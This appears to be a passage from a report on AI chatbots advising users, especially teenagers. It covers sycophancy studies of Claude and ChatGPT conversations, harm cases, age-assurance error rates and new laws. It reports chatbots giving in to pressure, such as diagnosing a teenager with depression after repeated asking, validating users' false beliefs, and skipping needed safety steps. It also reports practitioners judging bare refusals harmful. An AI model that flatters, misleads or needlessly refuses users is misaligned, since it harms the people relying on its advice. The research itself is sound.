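| Giving personal medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Giving a medical diagnosis | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |

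In one conversation, a chatbot that had the instructions declined to diagnose a teenager who accepted its answer. When the same teenager kept asking, it said by the seventh message that the teenager had depression. A teenager could easily take such a reply as confirming what they already suspected and use it to decide about treatment or medication.

Declining help also raised failures on emotional dependence, by 17.6 points without the instructions but only 1.6 points with them.

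Mock and colleagues examined the saved reasoning that nine chatbots produced before replying. When the reasoning missed the risk, 66% of the replies failed. The failure rate was not much better, at 58%, when the reasoning identified the risk but included a plan for only some of the necessary steps. It was 14% when the plan included every step.

In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but deliberately skipped or postponed a required step, almost always because the teenager had refused it. This resembles the way assistants drop a correct answer when an adult objects. Respecting a refusal isn't always wrong, though, and the clinicians found it hard to agree on how actively a chatbot should raise risks that the teenager hadn't mentioned.

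SAFE-Teen has some weaknesses as evidence about teenagers. No adolescents checked whether the simulated messages were realistic, although clinicians judged the sample they saw to be mostly or very realistic. The grader agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement was moderate on whether a reply was good enough, and that comparison covered only 58 cases.

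More importantly, the researchers didn't run the same scenarios with simulated adults, so their results don't show whether teenagers are at special risk. The assistants gave way to simulated teenagers, but medical tests have found assistants giving way to simulated patients in general. The instructions also combined the user's age with detailed guidance, so the results don't show how much difference the age alone made. And a company can use such instructions only if it knows, or can guess, that the user is a teenager.

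### When refusing is not safe

Several tests of child safety count refusals as successes, because a chatbot that refused every risky request from a teenager would avoid giving dangerous advice. Cha and colleagues asked whether people who work with vulnerable young people agree.

In July and August 2025, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each practitioner read two or three messages written as if by a young person in trouble, with two chatbot replies to each message. The researchers based the messages on documented cases of harm. They took the replies from real models and chose pairs that differed in length, in whether the chatbot refused and in whether it recommended outside support. The practitioners then said how they would have responded, and whether each reply would leave the young person better or worse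 off.

Practitioners consistently saw bare refusals as harmful. A young person who has finally asked for help and gets none may conclude that asking is pointless. One practitioner thought it irresponsible to leave a child without follow-up or another route to support.

But the practitioners were just as critical of replies that helped with the request and missed the problem behind it. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One chatbot suggested gifts and didn't mention the age difference. One practitioner said it catered to the user and missed a chance to help. This is a serious case of an assistant going along with a mistake by not mentioning it. The practitioners preferred a reply that raised the age gap at once and said the relationship wasn't okay.

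They also disliked advice that sounded sensible but assumed too much. A reply to a child who planned to run away recommended finding somewhere with safe housing, food and support. A practitioner objected that many of the students they worked with were far too young to judge whether a place was safe. Another reply told a child who didn't have enough food to talk to a parent, which could backfire if the parent's addiction was the reason. An experienced adult might notice that such advice didn't fit, but a child may follow it.

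The practitioners accepted plain warnings. One praised a reply that told a teenager who was considering having a baby about the costs of raising a child, and called it a reality check. Others valued replies that told young people when something was illegal. The practitioners wanted the most important point at the top, because children may not read past the first paragraph. They also warned that words such as "abuse" can drive away a young person who doesn't see the situation that way.

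These are professional judgements about single replies from 2025 models, and nobody measured what happened to a young person afterwards. The practitioners also disagreed. In one case, one thought it was dangerous to advise a child to speak to their mother, while another endorsed the advice. Still, their objection to refusals is compatible with SAFE-Teen's findings, because a chatbot can refuse to diagnose a teenager, even under pressure, and still help them find someone who can.

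Most of the practitioners wanted chatbots to ask about a young person's circumstances before giving advice, much as investment advisers must. Some worried that this would lead children to reveal too much about themselves. For questions where age matters, one suggested that the chatbot set out what applies at each age, so that young people could find the right answer without saying how old they are. That works for rules with an age limit, but not for advice to talk to a parent, because whether that is safe depends on the young person's circumstances.

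## Records of real use, surveys and reported cases

Records of real conversations can show how often assistants agree too readily outside tests, though they rarely show what the user did afterwards. Surveys estimate how many people ask AI for advice. Reported cases show how a conversation might lead to harm, but not how often that happens.

### People asking Claude what to do

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Researchers drew 1 million conversations at random from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, about 6%, as requests for personal guidance. "Should I…?" questions counted, but requests for general information didn't. Health and wellness made up 27% of the requests,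 careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

A Claude model then graded the conversations on whether the assistant was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It rated 9% of all conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because 12% of all conversations were about relationships, the sycophantic ones among them made up 3% of the total, or about a third of all sycophantic conversations.

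The rates seem to be lower for health, finance and law. The Diff's compilation of the study's figures, a weaker source than the study itself, puts health at 2.9%, the lowest of the nine topics. If that figure is right and spirituality makes up about 4% of the conversations, the remaining topics must average roughly 6–7%. Those topics include finance and law, but also careers and parenting, so any one of them could have a higher rate than the average.

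The low rate of 2.9% isn't directly comparable with the results of the medical tests, in which most models eventually gave way, because the scripted patients in those tests kept pressing and most people who ask Claude for guidance don't. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in an average of 15% across the other topics.

Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. An overall rate of 9% is slightly too low to fit both figures, so the three rates may not all describe the same sample. People pushed back more often about relationships, but this explains little of the gap. If pushback made no difference within a topic, the larger share of relationship conversations among those with pushback would produce a gap of less than one percentage point.

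This comparison doesn't prove that pushback makes Claude more sycophantic. A heated, one-sided story might produce both the objections and the sycophancy. The grader also counted backing down as sycophancy, and Claude can back down only if somebody objects.

The 9% figure also leaves out some of the agreement that matters most for novices. If the student with the tuition money never mentions his bill, the grader is no more likely than Claude to notice the omission.

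### What is at stake in these conversations

People asked Claude about immigration, caring for infants, medication doses and credit card debt. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that 94% of the legal conversations in the study were rated high-stakes, as were 82% of those about parenting, 81% about health and 80% about finance. Some users told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

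Anthropic says that Claude appropriately acknowledges its limits in such settings and recommends human guidance, but the figures ThePrint reports are less reassuring. Claude acknowledged its limits in 47% of guidance conversations and in 72% of those with very high stakes. Some of the remaining very high-stakes conversations may have contained good advice that needed no caveat, but a user with no professional to consult especially needs to know when an answer is uncertain.

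Parents pushed back in 7.9% of conversations, and those conversations averaged under seven turns. Claude was therefore under little pressure to drop a correct warning about a child. But parents who accept the first answer and leave won't catch a mistake in it, and many people asking about infant care are presumably caring for a baby for the first time.

ThePrint also reports that 38% of users changed the direction of a conversation by adding details partway through. A late detail could help the assistant by revealing that a plan is dangerous, but it could just as easily mislead the assistant by further supporting the user's side of a quarrel.

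Only 22% of people mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would have asked instead. Luettgau and colleagues' experiment with a different assistant suggests that many people follow such advice.

### Whether retraining helped

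Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to lead to sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving Claude a large amount of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

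The researchers tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations with the company through the feedback button. The researchers gave each new model the start of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as its own, and had it continue. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies.

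On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved on other topics, although the new training conversations were only about relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 didn't give in, and replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

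The result is encouraging but, as Anthropic acknowledges, doesn't show how much the new training contributed, because many other things changed between the two models. The test also used conversations chosen because earlier models had failed them. If some of those failures were Opus 4.6's own, the selection alone would make its successor look somewhat better. The rate halved on this test, but it may have changed by more or less than that in ordinary conversations.

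The improvement is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that assistants' slant towards users' views hasn't declined since 2024. They counted the arguments in first replies, whereas Anthropic trained its models mainly to withstand pressure later in a conversation. A model could become much better at holding its position when users push back and still give one-sided arguments in its first reply.

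### Severe distortion in 1.5 million conversations

A 9% rate of sycophancy includes a good deal of harmless flattery. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for rarer and more serious cases, in which a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Because transcripts seldom show what people actually value or do, the researchers mainly rated the potential for harm, from none to severe.

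The table gives the severe rates and approximate moderate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or gives invented information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
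| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |

These rates are low, but many people use assistants. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude might distort beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically came with a suspicion or theory, asked Claude to confirm it and built further claims on the answer. In most groups of these conversations, the distortion grew as they went on. This resembles the process in Batista and Griffiths' model, where an assistant supplies evidence that fits the user's guess, except that many of these users were asking for confirmation.

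The risk varied with the subject. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. In Anthropic's chart, the rate is about 3% for law and government and 1.2% for business and finance. Business and finance made up about a quarter of all conversations, and many of these were presumably routine work. The low average could therefore hide a higher rate among people deciding what to do with their savings, so it isn't strong evidence that investment advice is safe.

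Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them. Some had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions, and the reported consequences included lost money, legal trouble and damaged health. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to go against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then said they regretted it.

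These rates probably understate the harm, since a person who acts on bad advice may never return to the conversation to report the result, especially when the mistake takes months to show, as with a missed legal deadline.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when users had acted and regretted it, but were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, apparently because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false. A company relying on thumbs-up ratings would therefore learn of some mistakes but reward the ones that users never discover.

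Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training rewards behaviour of this kind. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that would distort a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used a reward model to score them. Selecting the highest-scoring reply did not clearly change the rate of distorting replies. The reward model was better than raw user approval in this respect, but did little to discourage such replies.

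In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Part of the increase could reflect a change in who sends feedback. For instance, as models make fewer basic errors, users have fewer to report, and emotional conversations make up more of the sample. Anthropic says sycophancy declined across its model generations, so an increase in risky conversations doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse.

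### How far to trust these rates

Both studies used AI models to judge the conversations because privacy mostly prevented researchers from reading them. When Sharma and colleagues compared their grader with human labels, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. Because the scale has only four levels, the grader and the humans could still often disagree about whether a case was moderate or severe.

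Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, those errors alone would account for 0.05 percentage points of the reported 0.076%, or about two-thirds. The screening step could instead make the figure too low, because it discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

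Both studies also cover only Anthropic's Claude, and other companies' services have different users and models that respond differently. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, so neither study can give a rate for teenagers. Some minors may use Claude anyway, but the published figures don't separate them out.

Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use roughly 250,000 conversations from the same service to study their own questions, though the groups saw only totals and categories. A Stanford University team found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or finance.

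The Stanford team also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. This is somewhat reassuring, because a person who edits an answer has at least read it. But people can direct an assistant without understanding the subject. Part of the problem for the student choosing a call option would be that the student, not the assistant, was directing the conversation.

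### ChatGPT histories and legal questions

People can also donate their conversations, so researchers don't have to depend on the company for them. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. The participants also completed a standard questionnaire on depression symptoms, and the researchers compared the 195 who had at least moderate symptoms to the other 571.

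People with more symptoms brought more personal problems to ChatGPT and used it more at night. They sought support in 11.3% of the conversations checked for support-seeking, compared with 5.3% for the others. Yet ChatGPT suggested seeing a professional in 16.9% of their health conversations, only slightly more than the 16.0% for everyone else.

Many health questions don't need a professional, so a 16% referral rate isn't necessarily too low. More worryingly, referrals hardly rose with apparent need. ChatGPT may have treated each conversation as ordinary and missed an unusual pattern across several months, which a friend who heard the same worry every week would be more likely to notice.

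Sehgal and colleagues found little sign that ChatGPT flattered distressed users more than others. The two groups' overall sycophancy scores were almost identical (3.86 and 3.83). ChatGPT agreed uncritically slightly more often with people who had more symptoms, but the difference wasn't robust once the researchers adjusted for topic, model, date and participants' characteristics. Vulnerable people may therefore face more risk from sycophancy because of what they ask about, even if the assistant treats them like everyone else. The finding is tentative because a small, older model assigned the labels and the researchers hadn't validated them.

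In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) examined 2,122 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They deliberately picked many that involved law, so the sample can't show how common legal questions are. Of the 1,367 conversations with legal content, 52% mainly asked about the user's own rights and options, such as whether a landlord could evict them, and 21% mainly asked for information or an explanation.

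Across all the conversations that sought guidance, users sent a median of two messages, and a typical message was 51 words long. Two messages of that length could hold a simple question about a deadline, but they leave little room for the terms of a lease, the dates of each letter and the other side's version of events. A quarter of these conversations also involved more than one area of law, which a layperson might not recognise.

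In 31% of the conversations, the request for guidance came only after the opening message. Someone might first ask what a term means, then whether to sue. An assistant that decided from the first message whether a user needed education or advice would get many of these conversations wrong. The study covers only the users' side, so it doesn't show how good the answers were. A language model did most of the labelling, though two reviewers with backgrounds in computer science checked 200 conversations and rarely disagreed about whether the user wanted guidance.

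### Teenagers' use and trust

Usage records contain the least information about teenagers, so estimates of their use come mostly from surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers in autumn 2025, 64% said they used chatbots, and about 12% said they had used them for emotional support or advice. Most teenagers who used chatbots therefore weren't asking them for personal guidance, or didn't think of it that way. For example, a teenager who asks whether a diet works may see the question as a search for information.

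Trust seems to vary with age even among teenagers. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Robb and Mann surveyed 1,060 people aged 13–17 for the campaign group Common Sense Media about AI companions, which are chatbots for personal conversation. They found that 72% had tried one. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 27% trusted the companions' advice, compared with 20% of those aged 15–17. The gap fits the idea that younger users are less wary, but half of the teenagers surveyed said they didn't trust the advice. Reported trust is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people who trusted a reply less were influenced by it just as much.

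Parents may not know that their children use AI for advice. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, including ordinary assistants used as companions. Emotional support or personal advice came up in 31% of posts in teenagers' forums and 19% in parents' forums. Romantic and sexual use came up more often in parents' forums (36%) than in teenagers' forums (25%).

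Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice problems that leave obvious signs. A sexual message stands out in a chat log, and hours of late-night use are hard to hide, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. A conversation about a teenager's plan to buy cryptocurrency or stop taking a medicine would also look ordinary. A parent who skimmed it would see polite, helpful text, and would have to think about the plan itself to see the danger.

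Parents wrote about restricting their child's use of AI in 39% of their posts, supervising it in 37%, and using the AI together with the child in only 3%. Joint use is the most likely of these to reveal a bad plan, because the parent would hear the question and could add what the child had left out.

These percentages are shares of posts rather than of families. Only 139 of the posts came from parents, and people tend to post when something has gone wrong. Some members of the teenagers' forums may be adults. The study is better evidence about what each group notices than about how many teenagers take advice.

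The FCA's survey on regulation suggests that young adults who invest may have a different kind of misplaced trust, but it doesn't show how often they acted on AI's answers or lost money.

### Cases of poisoning and litigation

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in a medical journal, describes one of the best-documented cases of harm after a chatbot's advice. A 60-year-old man came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later had hallucinations. After tests, doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, which is now rare. As he recovered, the man explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet, so after consulting ChatGPT he had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months.

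The poisoning is well established, but the conversation is known only from the patient's account, because the doctors never saw it. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It had a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

If the man received a similar answer, the assistant failed by not asking what the substance was for, rather than by flattering him. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer might have been correct for another purpose. The man's plan failed because he assumed the answer applied to food, and that question could have tested his assumption. He had studied nutrition at college, so he may have known enough to form a theory but not enough to see the danger in it.

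In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over a woman's use of ChatGPT in a legal dispute. She had settled a disability claim against the insurer and later wanted to reopen it. According to Nippon, her lawyer told her that she couldn't, and ChatGPT supported her suspicions about the lawyer's advice. Nippon alleges that she then dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to produce a series of baseless court filings. OpenAI said that the complaint had no merit.

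Court records can confirm that the woman settled and what she filed afterwards, but not that ChatGPT changed her mind. She might have already distrusted her lawyer and gone ahead without encouragement. The insurer also has an interest in presenting her filings as baseless, because it is trying to recover what it spent answering them.

If the allegations are true, this case differs from most of the dangers described so far because the woman's lawyer had already given her an unwelcome answer, and she asked the assistant for a second opinion. An agreeable assistant can do more harm here than by approving a plan nobody has examined, because it can talk a user out of good advice she already has.

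## Age checks: methods, errors and law

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band, from asking for a date of birth to inspecting a passport. Companies need it to give teenagers safeguards such as SAFE-Teen's instructions. Lawmakers increasingly require it for chatbots, usually to identify users under 18.

### Five ways to establish an age

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth or ticks a box and the company doesn't check the answer. This is cheap and reveals little about the user, but a 15-year-old can get past it by typing a different year. Self-declared trading experience failed in much the same way at Robinhood.

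Identity documents are much harder to fake. The company or a contractor reads the date of birth on a passport or driving licence and usually compares the photo with a live selfie to catch people using someone else's document. People without a document can't pass, and everyone else has to reveal far more than their age.

Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. A model trained on photos of people of known age predicts an age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, without identifying the person. The estimate can be wrong because faces age at different rates. A company that wants to keep out 17-year-olds therefore has to set its pass mark well above 18 and give adults who fall below it another way to prove their age.

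A phone or app store can also supply the age. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, the operating system will collect the user's age at account setup and send apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13–15, 16–17, or 18 and over. The app never handles an identity document or a face scan. But the Act doesn't require proof of the age entered, so the bracket may be wrong. A child who borrows a parent's tablet is reported as an adult, and a chatbot opened in a web browser may receive no age bracket.

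Age prediction uses a person's behaviour or messages to estimate whether they are a minor. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Giving a false birthday isn't enough to defeat this method, but the evidence is indirect. The method may mistake a tutor who asks about school algebra every afternoon for a pupil, or a teenager who asks about tax for an adult.

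### Error rates near 18

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation on millions of official photos, including visa photos and police mugshots. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results up to August 2025. The most accurate algorithms misjudged the ages of 18–24-year-olds by an average of 1.9 to 2.6 years, depending on the type of photo. With errors of that size, a pass mark of 18 would let many 17-year-olds through, so NIST also tested higher pass marks. The table covers Idemia's algorithm, which passed the fewest 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25.

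| Actual age | Share who passed at a pass mark of 25 | Share who passed at a pass mark of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 19 | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 3.3% |

The check keeps out nearly all minors only by also turning away nearly all of the youngest adults. At a pass mark of 25, 94% of 19-year-olds would need a second check, such as an identity document. If each year of age counts equally, 14.0% of adults aged 18 to 71 would need one. A pass mark of 28 raises that to 19.4%.

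Error rates depend heavily on the choice of software. The weakest algorithm passed 52.2% of 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25. Most algorithms were also more likely to pass underage girls than underage boys. The latest algorithm from Yoti, a large supplier, passed 11% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 12% of those born in East Asia, compared with about 1% and 2% of boys from the same regions.

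NIST used archived photos, so nobody could retake a bad picture or try to look older with make-up. Real selfies might give better or worse results. The software has also changed since. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a lowest false positive rate of 1.7% at a pass mark of 25 in NIST's May 2026 results. This is close to the 1.9% in the table, which suggests the best algorithms perform about as well as before, although the two figures may cover different mixes of ages.

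Australia ran its own tests before it barred under-16s from social media. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) covers 13 suppliers of age estimation. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. When systems required an estimated age of at least 19 to enforce a limit of 18, most correctly passed at least 92% of adults. The report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect estimation to enforce an exact age limit. A company must either accept a margin of error or add a buffer, which inevitably blocks some people who are old enough.

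The trial found that this "grey zone" extends two to three years on either side of the age limit, according to Biometric Update. When the limit was 13, systems wrongly rejected 22% of 13-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds.

The Australian Government presented the trial as showing that age assurance is practical and effective. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer and that some members resigned in protest. NIST's separate tests also found the grey zone, so that finding doesn't depend on who is right about the trial.

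### What happens to 1,000 users

OpenAI describes its age prediction as "not perfect" but gives no error rates on its help page, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 120 of whom are minors, and a predictor catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 8% of the adults as minors.

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 108 | 12 | 120 |
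| Adults | About 70 | About 810 | 880 |

The predictor wrongly flags only 8% of adults, yet adults make up about 39% of the people it flags because they far outnumber minors. That share would be larger on a service with fewer minors. If 30 of the 1,000 users were under 18, the same predictor would flag 27 minors and about 78 adults, so roughly three-quarters of the flagged users would be adults.

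The company could flag only the users it is surest are minors. It would then wrongly flag fewer adults but miss more than 12 minors. Which error is worse depends on what the flag does. An adult loses little if it blocks violent role-play for a day, but may lose a great deal if it shuts them out of a work account.

The wrongly flagged adults would probably be younger than adult users in general, because a 19-year-old's topics and hours are likely to resemble a 17-year-old's more than a 50-year-old's do. If all 70 were 19 and appealed with a selfie, the Idemia algorithm at a pass mark of 25 would clear only about four, and the rest would need to show a document.

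### What the companies do

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). OpenAI moves an account that seems to belong to a minor to ChatGPT for Teens, even if its owner gave an adult date of birth. The user can still ask questions and get help with schoolwork. This version shows no advertisements and reduces content such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic role-play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. A parent who links an account can manage some settings but can't read the conversations.

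Those examples all concern sensitive content, not flattery or whether ChatGPT examines a teenager's plan to spend all her savings. OpenAI may have other safeguards for teenagers, but a filter for violent or sexual material would not stop ChatGPT from politely endorsing a bad investment.

Adults whom the system has moved into the teen version can appeal through their account settings. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age. OpenAI says it receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the images, which Persona deletes within seven days.

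Mistaking a teenager for an adult is harder to correct than the reverse. If the system moves a 16-year-old into the adult version, a linked parent may get a warning, but OpenAI doesn't let parents verify a teenager's age. The teenager has to do it, and one who prefers the adult version has little reason to.

In 2025 Google also began estimating the ages of US account holders from activity such as their searches and the YouTube videos they watched. Adults it mistakes for minors can verify their age with an identity document or a selfie. Google offers Gemini to teenagers with stricter content rules, and to children under 13 when a parent allows it.

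Anthropic and Character.AI exclude minors instead, though to different degrees. Anthropic requires Claude's users to confirm they are at least 18. Its software flags conversations in which a user claims to be younger, and the company closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and combined its own age prediction with checks by outside companies.

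### The law in December 2026

Since January 2026, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has required companies to take certain steps when they know a user is a minor, such as reminding the user every three hours to take a break. On 10 September 2026, the governor signed a stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces those requirements. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July.

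Adam's Law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose assistants. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They can rely on age signals from app stores where available. For other users, the attorney general's draft rules would allow facial age estimation, government documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age.

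The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", diagnosing children, or discouraging them from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult. Before releasing a new chatbot, companies must assess and reduce foreseeable risks to children, including financial harm. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can sue, but a financial loss must exceed $1,000.

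The flattery rule covers only one form of sycophancy. If an assistant calmly tells a 16-year-old that her cryptocurrency plan makes sense, it has endorsed the plan without praising her excessively. The duty to reduce financial harm may matter more here because it depends on what could happen to the child, not on the assistant's tone.

New York's law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, goes further. From 1 January 2027, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) will bar chatbots from "flattery or sycophancy" with minors and with anyone whose age the company hasn't properly checked. The Act defines neither term. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. The experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed also disagreed about what counts as sycophancy.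 Companies can accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either doesn't require government documents or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

Another part of the New York law could make some advice worse. For the same users, it bars a chatbot from using health information that it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Someone who mentioned taking a blood thinner on Monday and asks about painkillers on Wednesday might get an answer that ignores the blood thinner. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is also off by default for children, except for information needed to keep the child safe.

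Colorado has also enacted an age-estimation requirement for conversational AI, and Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures that year. The table covers the US federal level and other jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Enacted rules | Proposals and announcements |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before online services knowingly collect personal data from children under 13. | The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would require age checks and ban AI companions for minors. |
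| European Union | The AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to protect them. | In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with parental consent from 13. The resolution isn't binding. |
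| United Kingdom | The Online Safety Act requires highly effective age checks on services that allow pornography or certain other content harmful to children. It covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content, but not every private chatbot. | In February 2026, the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. |
| Australia | Major social media platforms must keep under-16s from holding accounts. Industry codes in force since March 2026 require AI companion services to check ages before offering sexual or self-harm content. | The government has promised a broader duty of care for online services. |

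Rules outside the United States mostly target sexual content, self-harm and social media. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities comes closest to covering bad advice, and it can protect adults. But the ban doesn't list inexperience alone as a vulnerability, and it may not apply to an assistant that agrees with all users, because such an assistant may not be exploiting any particular person.

### Arguments over age checks

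The privacy objection is that adults misjudged by the software have to reveal more about themselves. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many misclassified adults mind this more than the extra step. Such data can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos, which the contractor used to review age appeals.

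Prompt deletion reduces this danger, and New York generally requires companies to delete age data immediately after a check. Age prediction avoids collecting documents from most people, but it also intrudes on privacy, because the company analyses the habits of every adult whose age it hasn't verified. Where the option is available, ChatGPT users can stop this analysis by verifying their age, which means giving Persona a selfie or a document.

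Age checks can also exclude people who are entitled to use a service. Someone who looks young and has no identity document may fail every available test. The Australian trial found that some systems were less accurate for women and non-Caucasian users near the age limits, and that suppliers had too few Indigenous faces in their training data. Offering several methods helps only if people who fail one can pass another.

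Determined teenagers can evade some checks by using an older sibling's account, or by running a freely available model on their own computer, where no company checks anything. A teenager who gets past a check receives the adult version, so the protections most reliably reach honest and less determined teenagers. The protections still have some value, because many young people won't bother to evade a check that leaves them with a useful assistant, though they have much more reason to evade one that locks them out.

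Some laws make it easier for companies to exclude children than to admit them. Under Adam's Law, a company that bars children only has to check ages and publish how it does so. A company that admits them must carry out risk assessments, build parental controls and eventually pay for independent audits. Some companies may bar teenagers because that is cheaper than making their assistants safe for them.

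If a company barred teenagers altogether, they would lose help with schoolwork and a place to ask about health or family problems they can't raise at home. The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed worried about refusing young people in trouble, and a ban would refuse them before they could ask for help. Adam's Law allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but that doesn't help children who are barred from using them.

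In the United States, these laws may also face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. Laws that restrict flattery affect ordinary conversation much more, so courts won't necessarily treat them the same way.

### Age and inexperience

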